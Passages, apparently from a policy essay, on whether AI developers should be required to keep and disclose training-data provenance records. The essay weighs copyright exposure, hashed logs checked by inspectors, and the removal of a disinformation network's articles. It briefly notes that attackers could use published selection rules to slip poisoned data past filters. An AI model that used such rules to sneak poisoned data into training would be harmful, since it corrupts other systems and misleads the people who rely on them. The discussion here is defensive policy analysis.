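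Developers also have reasons to keep their sources secret. Mahari and colleagues cite copyright scrutiny as a second disincentive, since a detailed list of sources would help people who want to sue. Competitors could copy a good selection of data, and attackers could use published selection rules to get poisoned data past the filters. Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason to exempt anyone from disclosure, because the exemption could hide violations. The other two concerns are reasons to show the records to inspectors instead of the public. A developer could publish only a hash of the log at the time of training, and an inspector could later check the full log against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. But this requires competent inspectors, and a shortage of national authorities was one reason the EU postponed its rules.

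The main difficulty with web-scale data is that even a complete and accurate provenance record may reveal very little. It can show that a sentence came from a certain page on a certain day, but not who wrote it, why, or whether it is true. The Pravda network's articles, for example, would have accurate provenance records. Once somebody has identified the network, a developer can use those records to find and remove everything from its sites before the next training run.

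The audits count missing records, not the resulting harm, so they cannot show how many failures a legal duty would prevent. The case for a legal duty seems strongest for systems that make decisions about people using datasets of modest size, where records are easy to keep and staff can trace a bad label to its source. For large language models, automatic logs are probably worth requiring because they take so little effort, but they would mostly help developers clean up after an attack.
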